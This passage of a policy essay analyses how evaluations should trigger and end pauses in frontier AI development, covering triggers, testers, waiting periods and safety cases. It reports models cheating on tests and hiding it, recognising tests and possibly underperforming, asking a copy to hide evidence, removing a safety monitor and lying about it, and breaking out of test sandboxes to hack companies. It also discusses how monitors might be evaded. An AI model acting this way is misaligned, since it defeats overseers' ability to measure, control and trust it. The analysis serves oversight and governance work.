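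Evidence from inside companies also suggests that coding benchmarks make models look more independent than they are. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents (models that work through a task on their own) completed 46 percent of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. In METR's terms, that is a horizon of a few hours at most. OpenAI's tasks and scoring differ from METR's, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them is large. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is also growing. In a list that Witkin quotes, METR pointed out that its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents, and seldom require careful use of a limited resource.

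These differences should make a trigger based on coding tasks go off early, but it could also go off late. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. A company can work much faster by giving agents the first kind of task and leaving the second to people, and a test of whether a model can do everything alone would not detect that speedup.

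### When a more realistic test disagrees

By 2025 the leading models were beating experts on written tests of virology and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial of whether this knowledge would help a beginner do laboratory work. The trial was the largest public test of whether AI helps people with dangerous biology, and its results were very different from those of the written tests.

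Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (automatic filters) switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, each person worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody told the participants which methods or materials to use, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

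The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, against 55.3 percent without it), and they did so about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

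Part of the explanation is how well the novices themselves elicited useful answers from the models. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for molecular cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices could not always tell. A written test can't detect this problem because no novices take part in it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

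The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline result suggests. So few people finished that only a very large effect would have shown up. By the standard formula, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. Karnofsky's biological threshold gives the attacker six months, about three times as long as these participants had. The models tested are also more than a year old. Still, the trial shows that a company can't infer real-world danger directly from a benchmark, and that the better test takes months, in which time the company may release a new model.

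### Shown to be dangerous, or not ruled out

Test results rarely give a clear yes or no, so a pause rule has to specify what happens when the result is unclear. Suppose a cyberattack test consists of 10 attempts, and a success rate of 30 percent is considered dangerous. A model whose true rate is exactly 30 percent will, by luck, succeed 6 or more times in about 5 percent of such tests and fail every time in about 3 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, testers therefore need at least 6 successes to show that the model is dangerous, and no successes to show that it isn't.

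A result of 1 to 5 successes is inconclusive. If the rule stops work only when testers have shown danger, the company continues, and anyone who wants a pause must find better evidence. If the rule stops work unless testers have ruled danger out, the company must stop and find better evidence itself. The choice between these rules can matter more than whether the threshold is 20 or 30 percent.

The burden of proof also affects how well companies test. A company that must stop only on proof of danger benefits most from a small, weak test, which will rarely prove anything. If it must stop until it can rule danger out, it has a reason to run more attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 narrows the range of inconclusive results from 1–5 out of 10 to roughly 23–38 out of 100. Putting the burden on the company is also fairer, since it has the model, the staff and the money.

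A rule that requires a pause whenever tests can't rule out a danger will produce false alarms. No test can rule out a danger completely, so a rule that demanded certainty would amount to an immediate pause. The rule therefore has to name a level of confidence and an amount of ability. For example, the pooled estimate from the biology trial does not show, at 95 percent confidence, that the models helped at all. It can't rule out that they doubled a novice's chance of success, but it does rule out that they tripled it. A company that ran this trial would have to stop if its threshold were a doubling, but could carry on if it were a tripling. The companies that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive biology tests were already acting on dangers they could not rule out.

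*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, describes Anthropic's threshold for automated research as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic stated in August 2026 that its models had not reached this threshold, and invited METR to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. Their best guess was that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They thought about 80 percent of the speed-up came from using AI.

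The range from 1.3 to 3 includes the threshold of 2, so METR had not shown that Anthropic had crossed it, but nobody could rule it out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading of the findings and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold. Someone who wanted proof could disagree based on the same numbers.

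Ruling out a capability also takes the right kind of evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The survey was small, and METR's previous research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

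### How early the trigger has to be

The safety margin between the trigger and the dangerous level has to be at least as large as the growth in ability between tests.

Call the danger line D and the time between tests t. If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(t/d) between tests. Testers or users may also find a better way to bring out the abilities of a model that already exists, which multiplies its measured horizon by a further factor, e. A model that scores just under the trigger must still be under the danger line at the next test, so

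trigger = D / (2^(t/d) × e)

Suppose the danger line is a horizon of 100 hours, tests are six months apart, and better elicitation could multiply the measured horizon by 1.5. The danger line and the elicitation factor are illustrative assumptions. Newsroom America gives METR's doubling time as four months, so the horizon would double 1.5 times between tests, growing by a factor of 2.83. Including the elicitation gain raises the factor to 4.24, so the trigger is 100/4.24, or about 24 hours.

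In its January analysis, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at only 89 days. At that rate, horizons double slightly more than twice in six months, which makes the combined factor 6.2 and lowers the trigger to about 16 hours. The table also includes the slower trend from 2019 to 2025, when horizons doubled about every seven months, and a schedule with tests twice as often.

| Doubling time | Trigger with tests every six months | Trigger with tests every three months |
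|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 37 hours | 50 hours |
| 4 months | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| 89 days | 16 hours | 33 hours |

More frequent tests let a company go further before it has to stop, so it has a commercial reason to pay for them. Slow tests make it stop earlier. If each finding took 11 weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did, a six-month schedule would leave about eight and a half months between the measurement that passed a model and the next finding. At a four-month doubling time, the trigger would have to be set at about 15 hours instead of 24.

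The doubling time is itself a forecast and can be wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast that started from a leading model with a horizon of about five hours and predicted about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after that model, scored about 12 hours. At that rate, the horizon doubles every two months. If that pace continued, the trigger in the example would have to be about 8 hours. The Opus 4.6 score was noisy, so the real pace may have been slower, but a company that had set its trigger from the old trend would have had far less margin than it thought.

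Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the formula requires. Whether this continues up to 100 hours is less certain, because there was little to measure at that length.

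Some assessments build a safety margin into the finding instead of the trigger, by extending the finding to slightly more advanced models. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small steps from that model were also unlikely to be dangerous. When METR later tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (with a range from 75 to 350 minutes), it could check that the new model was only a small step, with no important change in design or training. Such a finding no longer applies once the developer changes its methods, even if it is recent.

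The formula doesn't account for errors in the test, which can be larger than the margin. With GPT-5.6 Sol's usual score of 11.3 hours, work would continue under either the 24-hour or the 16-hour trigger, but the top of its confidence interval, 40 hours, is above both. A score of 71 hours would also have exceeded both triggers, and 270 hours would have exceeded them by far more. A company that had not decided beforehand how to count cheating and which end of the interval to use could decide after seeing the scores whether the threshold had been crossed.

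### Models that recognise a test

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating raised its apparent ability. A model that deliberately did badly would be a worse problem for a pause rule, because its results wouldn't trigger the pause. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. A model that recognises a test could fail it on purpose, though it won't necessarily do so.

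Testers look for deliberate underperformance mainly in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. This review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming strategically, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), and also caught many cases of cheating. The method would miss a model that had learned to leave its intent to underperform out of its written reasoning. Fine-tuning the model to do well on the task is a useful second check because it can bring out an ability that the model holds back when prompted.

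METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing it, and METR thought the same monitoring would probably catch something worse. But METR also observed that the model was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI reported cases where the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. If a future model shows much less of this behaviour, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to evade the monitors. METR considers it impossible to tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because outsiders would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

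### Who should run the tests

A company's own staff can test a model during training, know how to get its best performance, and can examine its internals without asking permission, but they share the company's conflict of interest. Outside testers have less of a conflict but see only what the company shows them. The sensible division is for staff to run the frequent early tests, and for outsiders to repeat the decisive ones with tasks the company hasn't seen and write the finding on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

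Outsiders now see much more than they did a few years ago. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Internal models matter for a pause rule because companies use them for months before the public sees them. At Anthropic, METR's researchers also received scores for unreleased models and records of computing use, and held about 15 interviews with key staff. Two of the company's leading experts on the subject helped them throughout. Mowshowitz reports that the evidence for acceleration became noticeably stronger once METR included the unreleased models.

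Outside evaluators still lack the right to publish what they find. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report. METR did not change any conclusion because of this review, and both sides understood its purpose as checking for trade secrets. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

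Anthropic used a similar right much more heavily, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. These disclosures help, but if a finding like this one triggered a pause, neither the public nor rival companies could check whether the pause was justified.

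Outside testers also depend on companies to grant them access voluntarily. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on, and contrasts METR's position with the stricter independence required of bank examiners. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, and other companies may copy the arrangement, but Anthropic still controls that access. There are also few outside testers. METR warns on its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity means it may measure a model some time after release or skip it. A rule requiring an outside finding on every leading developer every three months would need many more people than METR has.

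## What has to stop, and for how long

Knowing that a model has crossed a threshold doesn't settle which work should stop, and stopping different activities reduces different risks. Anthropic has halted some activities and continued others. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that it had held back one frontier model from full use by its own staff and postponed its next large training run.

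### Five activities a trigger could stop

The table takes each halt on its own, as if everything else continued.

| Activity stopped | Risks this removes | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| The next large training run | New abilities from a stronger pretrained model, including ones nobody has a test for | Everything the current model can do, and whatever more training adds to it |
| Reinforcement learning on the current model | Further gains in skills such as hacking, and bad habits from badly designed rewards | The model's present abilities, better prompts and tools, and the next large run |
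| Use inside the company | Misuse by staff, and accidents when the model works on company systems | Theft of the weights, and misuse by customers if the model is already on sale |
| Use of the model to build its successor | Faster and faster research that people can't follow, and flaws that one model passes on to the next | Theft and misuse, and research by people and older models |
| Public release | Misuse by customers | Theft, misuse by staff, accidents in testing, and faster research |

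Withholding a model from release works well against misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented some of this year's worst accidents, which happened during testing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking ability, in one case by guessing passwords. Meta's Muse model reached the internet through a misconfigured test and hacked another company.

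The accidents also complicate broader halts, because testing is risky but a developer can't find out when it is safe to resume without it. When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, it also stopped evaluating them. Stopping evaluations makes sense while engineers repair the barriers around a model, but a long pause has to allow testing on machines cut off from outside networks.

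Theft is the hardest risk to reduce by stopping work, because weights can be stolen whether or not anyone uses them. Only the two halts to training help, because they keep the developer from producing more capable weights. To prevent the theft of an existing model, the developer has to improve security or delete the weights.

What should stop depends on what the test found. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon is dangerous mainly in the hands of outsiders, so the developer should withhold it from the public and guard the weights. Letting the developer's own programmers use it adds little to that danger. But if the test found that a model greatly speeds up AI research, withholding it from the public hardly helps, since the company could still use it to build the next model. Anthropic said in November that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding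 up its research. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models.

### Narrow and broad halts

A narrow halt costs less, and companies are more likely to agree to it, but it leaves staff and computers free for the closest work the rule still allows. If only the next large training run stops, the company can put the same resources into reinforcement learning, which made OpenAI's o3 far more capable than GPT-4o even though their pretraining loss was almost the same.

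A broad halt leaves fewer such substitutes but costs more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the "costly delays" to the company's launches, and OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost". Neither company gave a figure for the cost.

Under the cost-loss rule, a halt that costs C and removes a share r of the risk is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds C/(r × L), where L is the cost of the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the harm would cost $1 trillion. Stopping only the use of a model to build its successor costs $200 million and removes 20 percent of the risk, while stopping all five activities costs $2 billion and removes 80 percent. The narrow halt is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1 percent. Extending it to all five activities costs another $1.8 billion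 and removes another 60 percent of the risk, which is worthwhile only above 0.3 percent. A single trigger would stop some work too early or other work too late, so it is better to set a lower trigger for the narrow halt than for the broad one.

Broad halts usually exempt safety research, and a company could do a good deal of ordinary development under that exemption without lying about it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is improving its reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models) and its pretraining data to make its models better aligned, meaning more likely to act as people intend. The same tasks and data also largely determine how capable a model becomes.

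### A halt with a date

An open-ended pause could last a month or ten years, so a company that agrees to one doesn't know how much it is giving up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed a speed limit of known duration on recursive self-improvement.

Under the proposal quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, starting after it trains each model that advances the frontier. According to Mathur, the company can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work during the wait, once it has cleared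 the model for internal use.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 protesters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement instead, outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. Amodei answers that recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of work. For years, companies have used models to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other end of the range, a future model might build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and he thinks no company should allow that. Anyone writing a ban would have to decide where in between the danger begins. The waiting period avoids this because it depends on the model's age, whatever the task.

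It still needs to define "significantly greater". A company could make ten upgrades of 5 percent each, none of them significant, and end up with a model 63 percent better. A law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. It should also cover copies saved partway through training, which a company might otherwise use before the waiting period begins.

### How much time a fixed wait buys

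Häggström, a critic who wants AI companies to stop altogether, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that AI will be beyond Anthropic's control after six more generations of Claude, and that nothing improves during each wait. The waits would then delay that loss of control by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

His assumptions can be applied to generations of any length. A wait of w days lengthens a g-day generation to g + w days, a fractional increase of w/g.

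| Length of a generation | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 33% | 50% |
| 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |
| 10 days | 140% | 600% | 900% |

A 14-day wait changes little while generations are months apart, as Häggström says. It matters more if AI makes the generations much shorter, which is the case Amodei is worried about. Suppose the first generation takes 180 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The first six generations take 354 days, and in this simple model all the generations after that take less than six more days. If a 14-day wait is added to each generation, none can take less than 14 days, so the first six take 438 days and the next six take at least another 84.

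At 60 to 90 days per wait, the same six generations would take 360 to 540 days longer. That would be close to what Amodei hoped for in September, when he wrote that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

But research continues during the wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because the company keeps doing research with its best older model, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

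A rough calculation gives similar results. If the new model makes research f times as fast as the old one does, each day of waiting still produces 1/f of a day's progress, so a wait of w days sets the company back w × (1 − 1/f) days. With a 60-day wait, the company loses 14 days if f is 1.3 and 30 days if f is 2. Over six generations, that adds up to 83 or 180 days, and Gould and Bostock's figure lies in between. If f were 10, the company would lose 54 of the 60 days.

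The wait therefore slows ordinary progress only a little, but it slows a sudden leap much more. This fits Amodei's comparison of the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor from running out of control, but not his hope of gaining a year or two, at least if Gould and Bostock's model is roughly right.

The wait also gives people time to examine the new model. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, or 77 days. An assessment of that length would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one, and a 14-day wait would end nine weeks before it was finished. Unless the agency extends the wait, it ends on its set date whatever the assessment has found. Amodei's wider proposal partly makes up for this. Mathur reports that Amodei also wants a law against training or deploying models that cross set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security,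 which would be an open-ended pause triggered by evaluations.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, complains that nothing in the proposal would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today", Common Dreams reports. Some supporters of a slowdown would agree with that description and not object. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Dean W. Ball, who signed an open letter calling for "pacing" and wants a temporary slowdown to a rate that is "still much faster than even today’s rate". Ball's baseline is the explosion of progress he expects without a slowdown, while Yoon's is the present rate. People who agree on "pacing" may not notice this difference until they have to specify a speed.

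### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed the other design from 30 November, which is "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

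A waiting period limits how often AI can help to improve AI, but it allows any level of ability given enough time. An evolving limit stops progress at a certain level of ability, no matter how quickly developers reach it. If safety research stalls, the limit doesn't move, and the halt could be very long. Altman had already moved in this direction at the United Nations in September, when he said that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

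OpenAI has not said how to measure the distance between AI and people. Its preferred measure, perplexity, compares models with each other, not with people. A model may also be far better than any mathematician at some problems and worse than a clerk at others, so the distance depends on which abilities count. The limit is also supposed to rise as people become more capable. If "people" includes people who use AI tools, every better model would raise the limit on the next one. The proposal isn't yet definite enough to stop anything. Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in the post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

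A third option is to limit capability growth directly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. Economic theory gives this idea some support. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who has to control a new technology while its developers learn about it privately, partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. They show that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can increase per unit of time, gives the best worst-case guarantee. It is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would not later want to abandon.

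The result depends on measuring "how much" of the technology there is, which is hard for AI. It also doesn't directly support Amodei's waiting period, because his rule doesn't limit how much better each new model can be.

### The case for and against stopping altogether

Amodei thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that companies could not build it safely. His position rests on his view that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrict their models, and that the right choices can make it very small.

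The first reason implies a rough limit on how long a pause could last. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only American companies paused and Chinese companies kept their pace, a six-month pause could use up the whole lead. The four months that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait would fit within that lead, but the year or two that Amodei wants would fit only if China also slowed down, which is why his plan includes talks with China and tighter limits on its access to advanced chips. The lead may last longer than his estimate suggests, since some Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and would slow down if those models stopped improving.

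Those who want a full stop mostly reject Amodei's third reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that it will be enough for much stronger ones. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who doesn't know where the edge is should stop, because slowing down only postpones the fall. He thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop even if its rivals don't. In Congress, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until federal rules are in place.

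The fog comparison is a persuasive argument for stopping only if researchers can't learn to make AI safe faster than AI becomes dangerous. If they can, slowing down gives them time to recognize the danger before they reach it. Amodei expects them to learn fast enough because he regards current models as an enormous and largely unused source of insight into what goes wrong. If they don't, a slowdown only delays the danger. Nobody has good evidence on whether safety research or the danger will advance faster, and someone who thinks the danger is close should want scaling paused while people find out.

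Westover and Sheffield argue, according to Common Dreams, that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This argument counts against evaluation-triggered pauses in general, and the failed and inconclusive tests of the past year give it some support. A halt to all large training runs would avoid the problem at first because it could begin without a test, but it would need a test to end unless it were permanent.

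### What accumulates during a pause

Another common objection to pausing is that it would only delay much of the progress, which would then arrive all at once. During a pause, factories keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas. The first new model after the pause can use all of these accumulated chips and ideas, known as an overhang.

The time horizons METR measures have been doubling about every four months. If a twelve-month pause stopped only large training runs, and all other progress continued and went into the next model, that model's horizon would be eight times as long. In the earlier example, where the trigger was 24 hours and the danger line was 100, a model just under the trigger before the pause could have a successor with a horizon of about 190 hours. That is past the danger line, and nobody would have tested anything in between. Without the pause, the increase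 would have come in several smaller steps.

That is an extreme case, since developers learn much of what they know by training large models and seeing what happens, and they can't learn from runs they haven't done. Companies would also order fewer chips if they expected a long pause, though a three-month pause would hardly affect orders they had placed a year earlier.

Even if progress caught up completely, the pause would still have given safety researchers a year to study existing models and companies a year to improve their security. The value of this work depends on whether its lessons would still apply to a model eight times stronger, and some probably wouldn't.

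The most practical response to the overhang is to restart gradually. Horizons normally grow eightfold over two six-month periods, so a developer could split the jump into two steps of normal size, training and testing an intermediate model before training the stronger one. The overhang is therefore a better argument against ending a pause abruptly than against starting one. But a gradual restart requires the rule to stay in force after the pause, when companies are in a hurry to use their new chips.

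The size of the overhang also depends on what the pause covers. If researchers are allowed to keep improving their methods, a training run within the legal limit may eventually produce the ability that set off the pause. Testers would have to keep evaluating the strongest models still permitted, and regulators would have to lower the training limit as those models approached the evaluation threshold.

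## What evidence should end a pause

A pause triggered by an evaluation should end only when somebody shows that continuing to scale is safe enough, rather than on a set date. A developer can do this by showing that the model lacks the dangerous capability after all, that safeguards would stop the harm, or that the model would not attempt it. Showing that the model would not attempt harm addresses only the risk that it will act against people on its own, because even a perfectly obedient model can help a criminal.

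Inability is the easiest of these to understand and the first to stop being true. Because the trigger is set below the dangerous level of capability, longer or more realistic tests may show that a model reached the trigger but still lacks the dangerous capability. The developer can then use that model, but it has learned little about the stronger one it wants to train next. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director, Painter (2025) said that companies were in effect relying on inability to argue that their models were safe, and that this was getting harder as testers ran short of tasks that models fail. He worried that companies would not move to other arguments fast enough, and would make "half-spirited efforts" to argue that their models were still incapable.

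Safeguards against outsiders don't have to weaken as models improve, because the company is still filtering requests from the same people, although each failure does more damage. Safeguards against the model itself become weaker, because a more capable model is better at finding gaps in them. It has always been hardest to show that a model would not attempt harm, because testers would need to know how it behaves in situations they can't safely stage, and models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running a model.

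A developer that keeps scaling will therefore first lose the argument that its models are unable to cause serious harm, and may later lose the argument that its safeguards would prevent that harm. It would then have to rely on the kind of evidence that testers know least how to collect.

### A safety case for a model past a cyber threshold

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. A company that wants to end a pause in training needs a safety case that covers development.

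A safety case has a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. For example, the evidence might be that a monitor caught all 300 attempted break-outs in a test. This supports the claim that the monitor would catch a real break-out, but only if there is a good argument that real attempts would resemble the 300 in the test.

In the earlier cyber threshold example, a company had to stop training a model that took over a simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose the company wants to train this model for three more months on sealed machines, without releasing it. Its overall claim is that this training adds only an acceptably small risk of a serious cyberattack. It can't argue that the model lacks the ability to carry out an attack, since the model has just shown that ability. The company's case might look like this invented example.

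| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals cannot steal the weights | Copying them takes two employees' approval | Hired attackers failed for three months | A state could try harder than the hired attackers |
| The model cannot reach outside systems | The machines have no internet connection | Copies of the model searched for a way out and found none | The extra training may make it better at this than the copies were |
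| Staff would stop a break-out in time (weakest step) | A monitor checks every action, and staff can shut the machines down | The monitor caught all 300 break-outs that testers staged | A real attempt may look different, or begin by disabling the monitor |

The case for ending the pause fails if someone steals the weights, or if the model escapes and nobody stops it in time. Sealing the machines and monitoring the model are supposed to back each other up, but a model skilled enough to escape from sealed machines is also more likely to know how to avoid the monitor.

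Recent accidents support these doubts. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. In October, it disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Staff may also react too late. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the agent could keep acting for an hour before staff pause it.

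The company could strengthen the weakest step by running the monitor on machines the model can't alter and asking people who did not build the monitor to stage the break-outs.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI adopted safety cases as a goal on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

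The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work, and keep agents' records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company that followed them would need a separate case for using the finished model, inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

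In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. His doubt seems right, because a safety case has to show how much risk remains, and following good practices can show only that a developer was careful. Aviation engineers can estimate the remaining risk partly from millions of hours of flight, but nobody has a comparable record for a newly trained model.

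### How many clean trials it takes

The monitor in the invented case caught all 300 staged break-outs. That sounds conclusive, but it leaves room for a miss rate of 1 in 100. If a monitor misses a fraction p of attempts, the probability that it catches n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

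(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3/n

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Even a serious failure rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks may not be low enough to end a pause. If a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, that rate means 100 serious failures a day.

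The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers reach 30,000 trials by running each of 300 scenarios 100 times. If the model always acts the same way in a given scenario, they have only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 again.

The trials are also weak evidence unless they resemble real use. If a model recognises 90% of the 30,000 trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 3,000 show how it would behave elsewhere. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, ten times higher than the testers think. If the model recognises every trial as a test, the results give no bound.

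For deliberate misuse, each trial should instead be a whole attack, with as many requests as a determined criminal would make, because criminals keep trying until something works. If a filter blocks 99.9 percent of harmful requests, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of getting through at least once.

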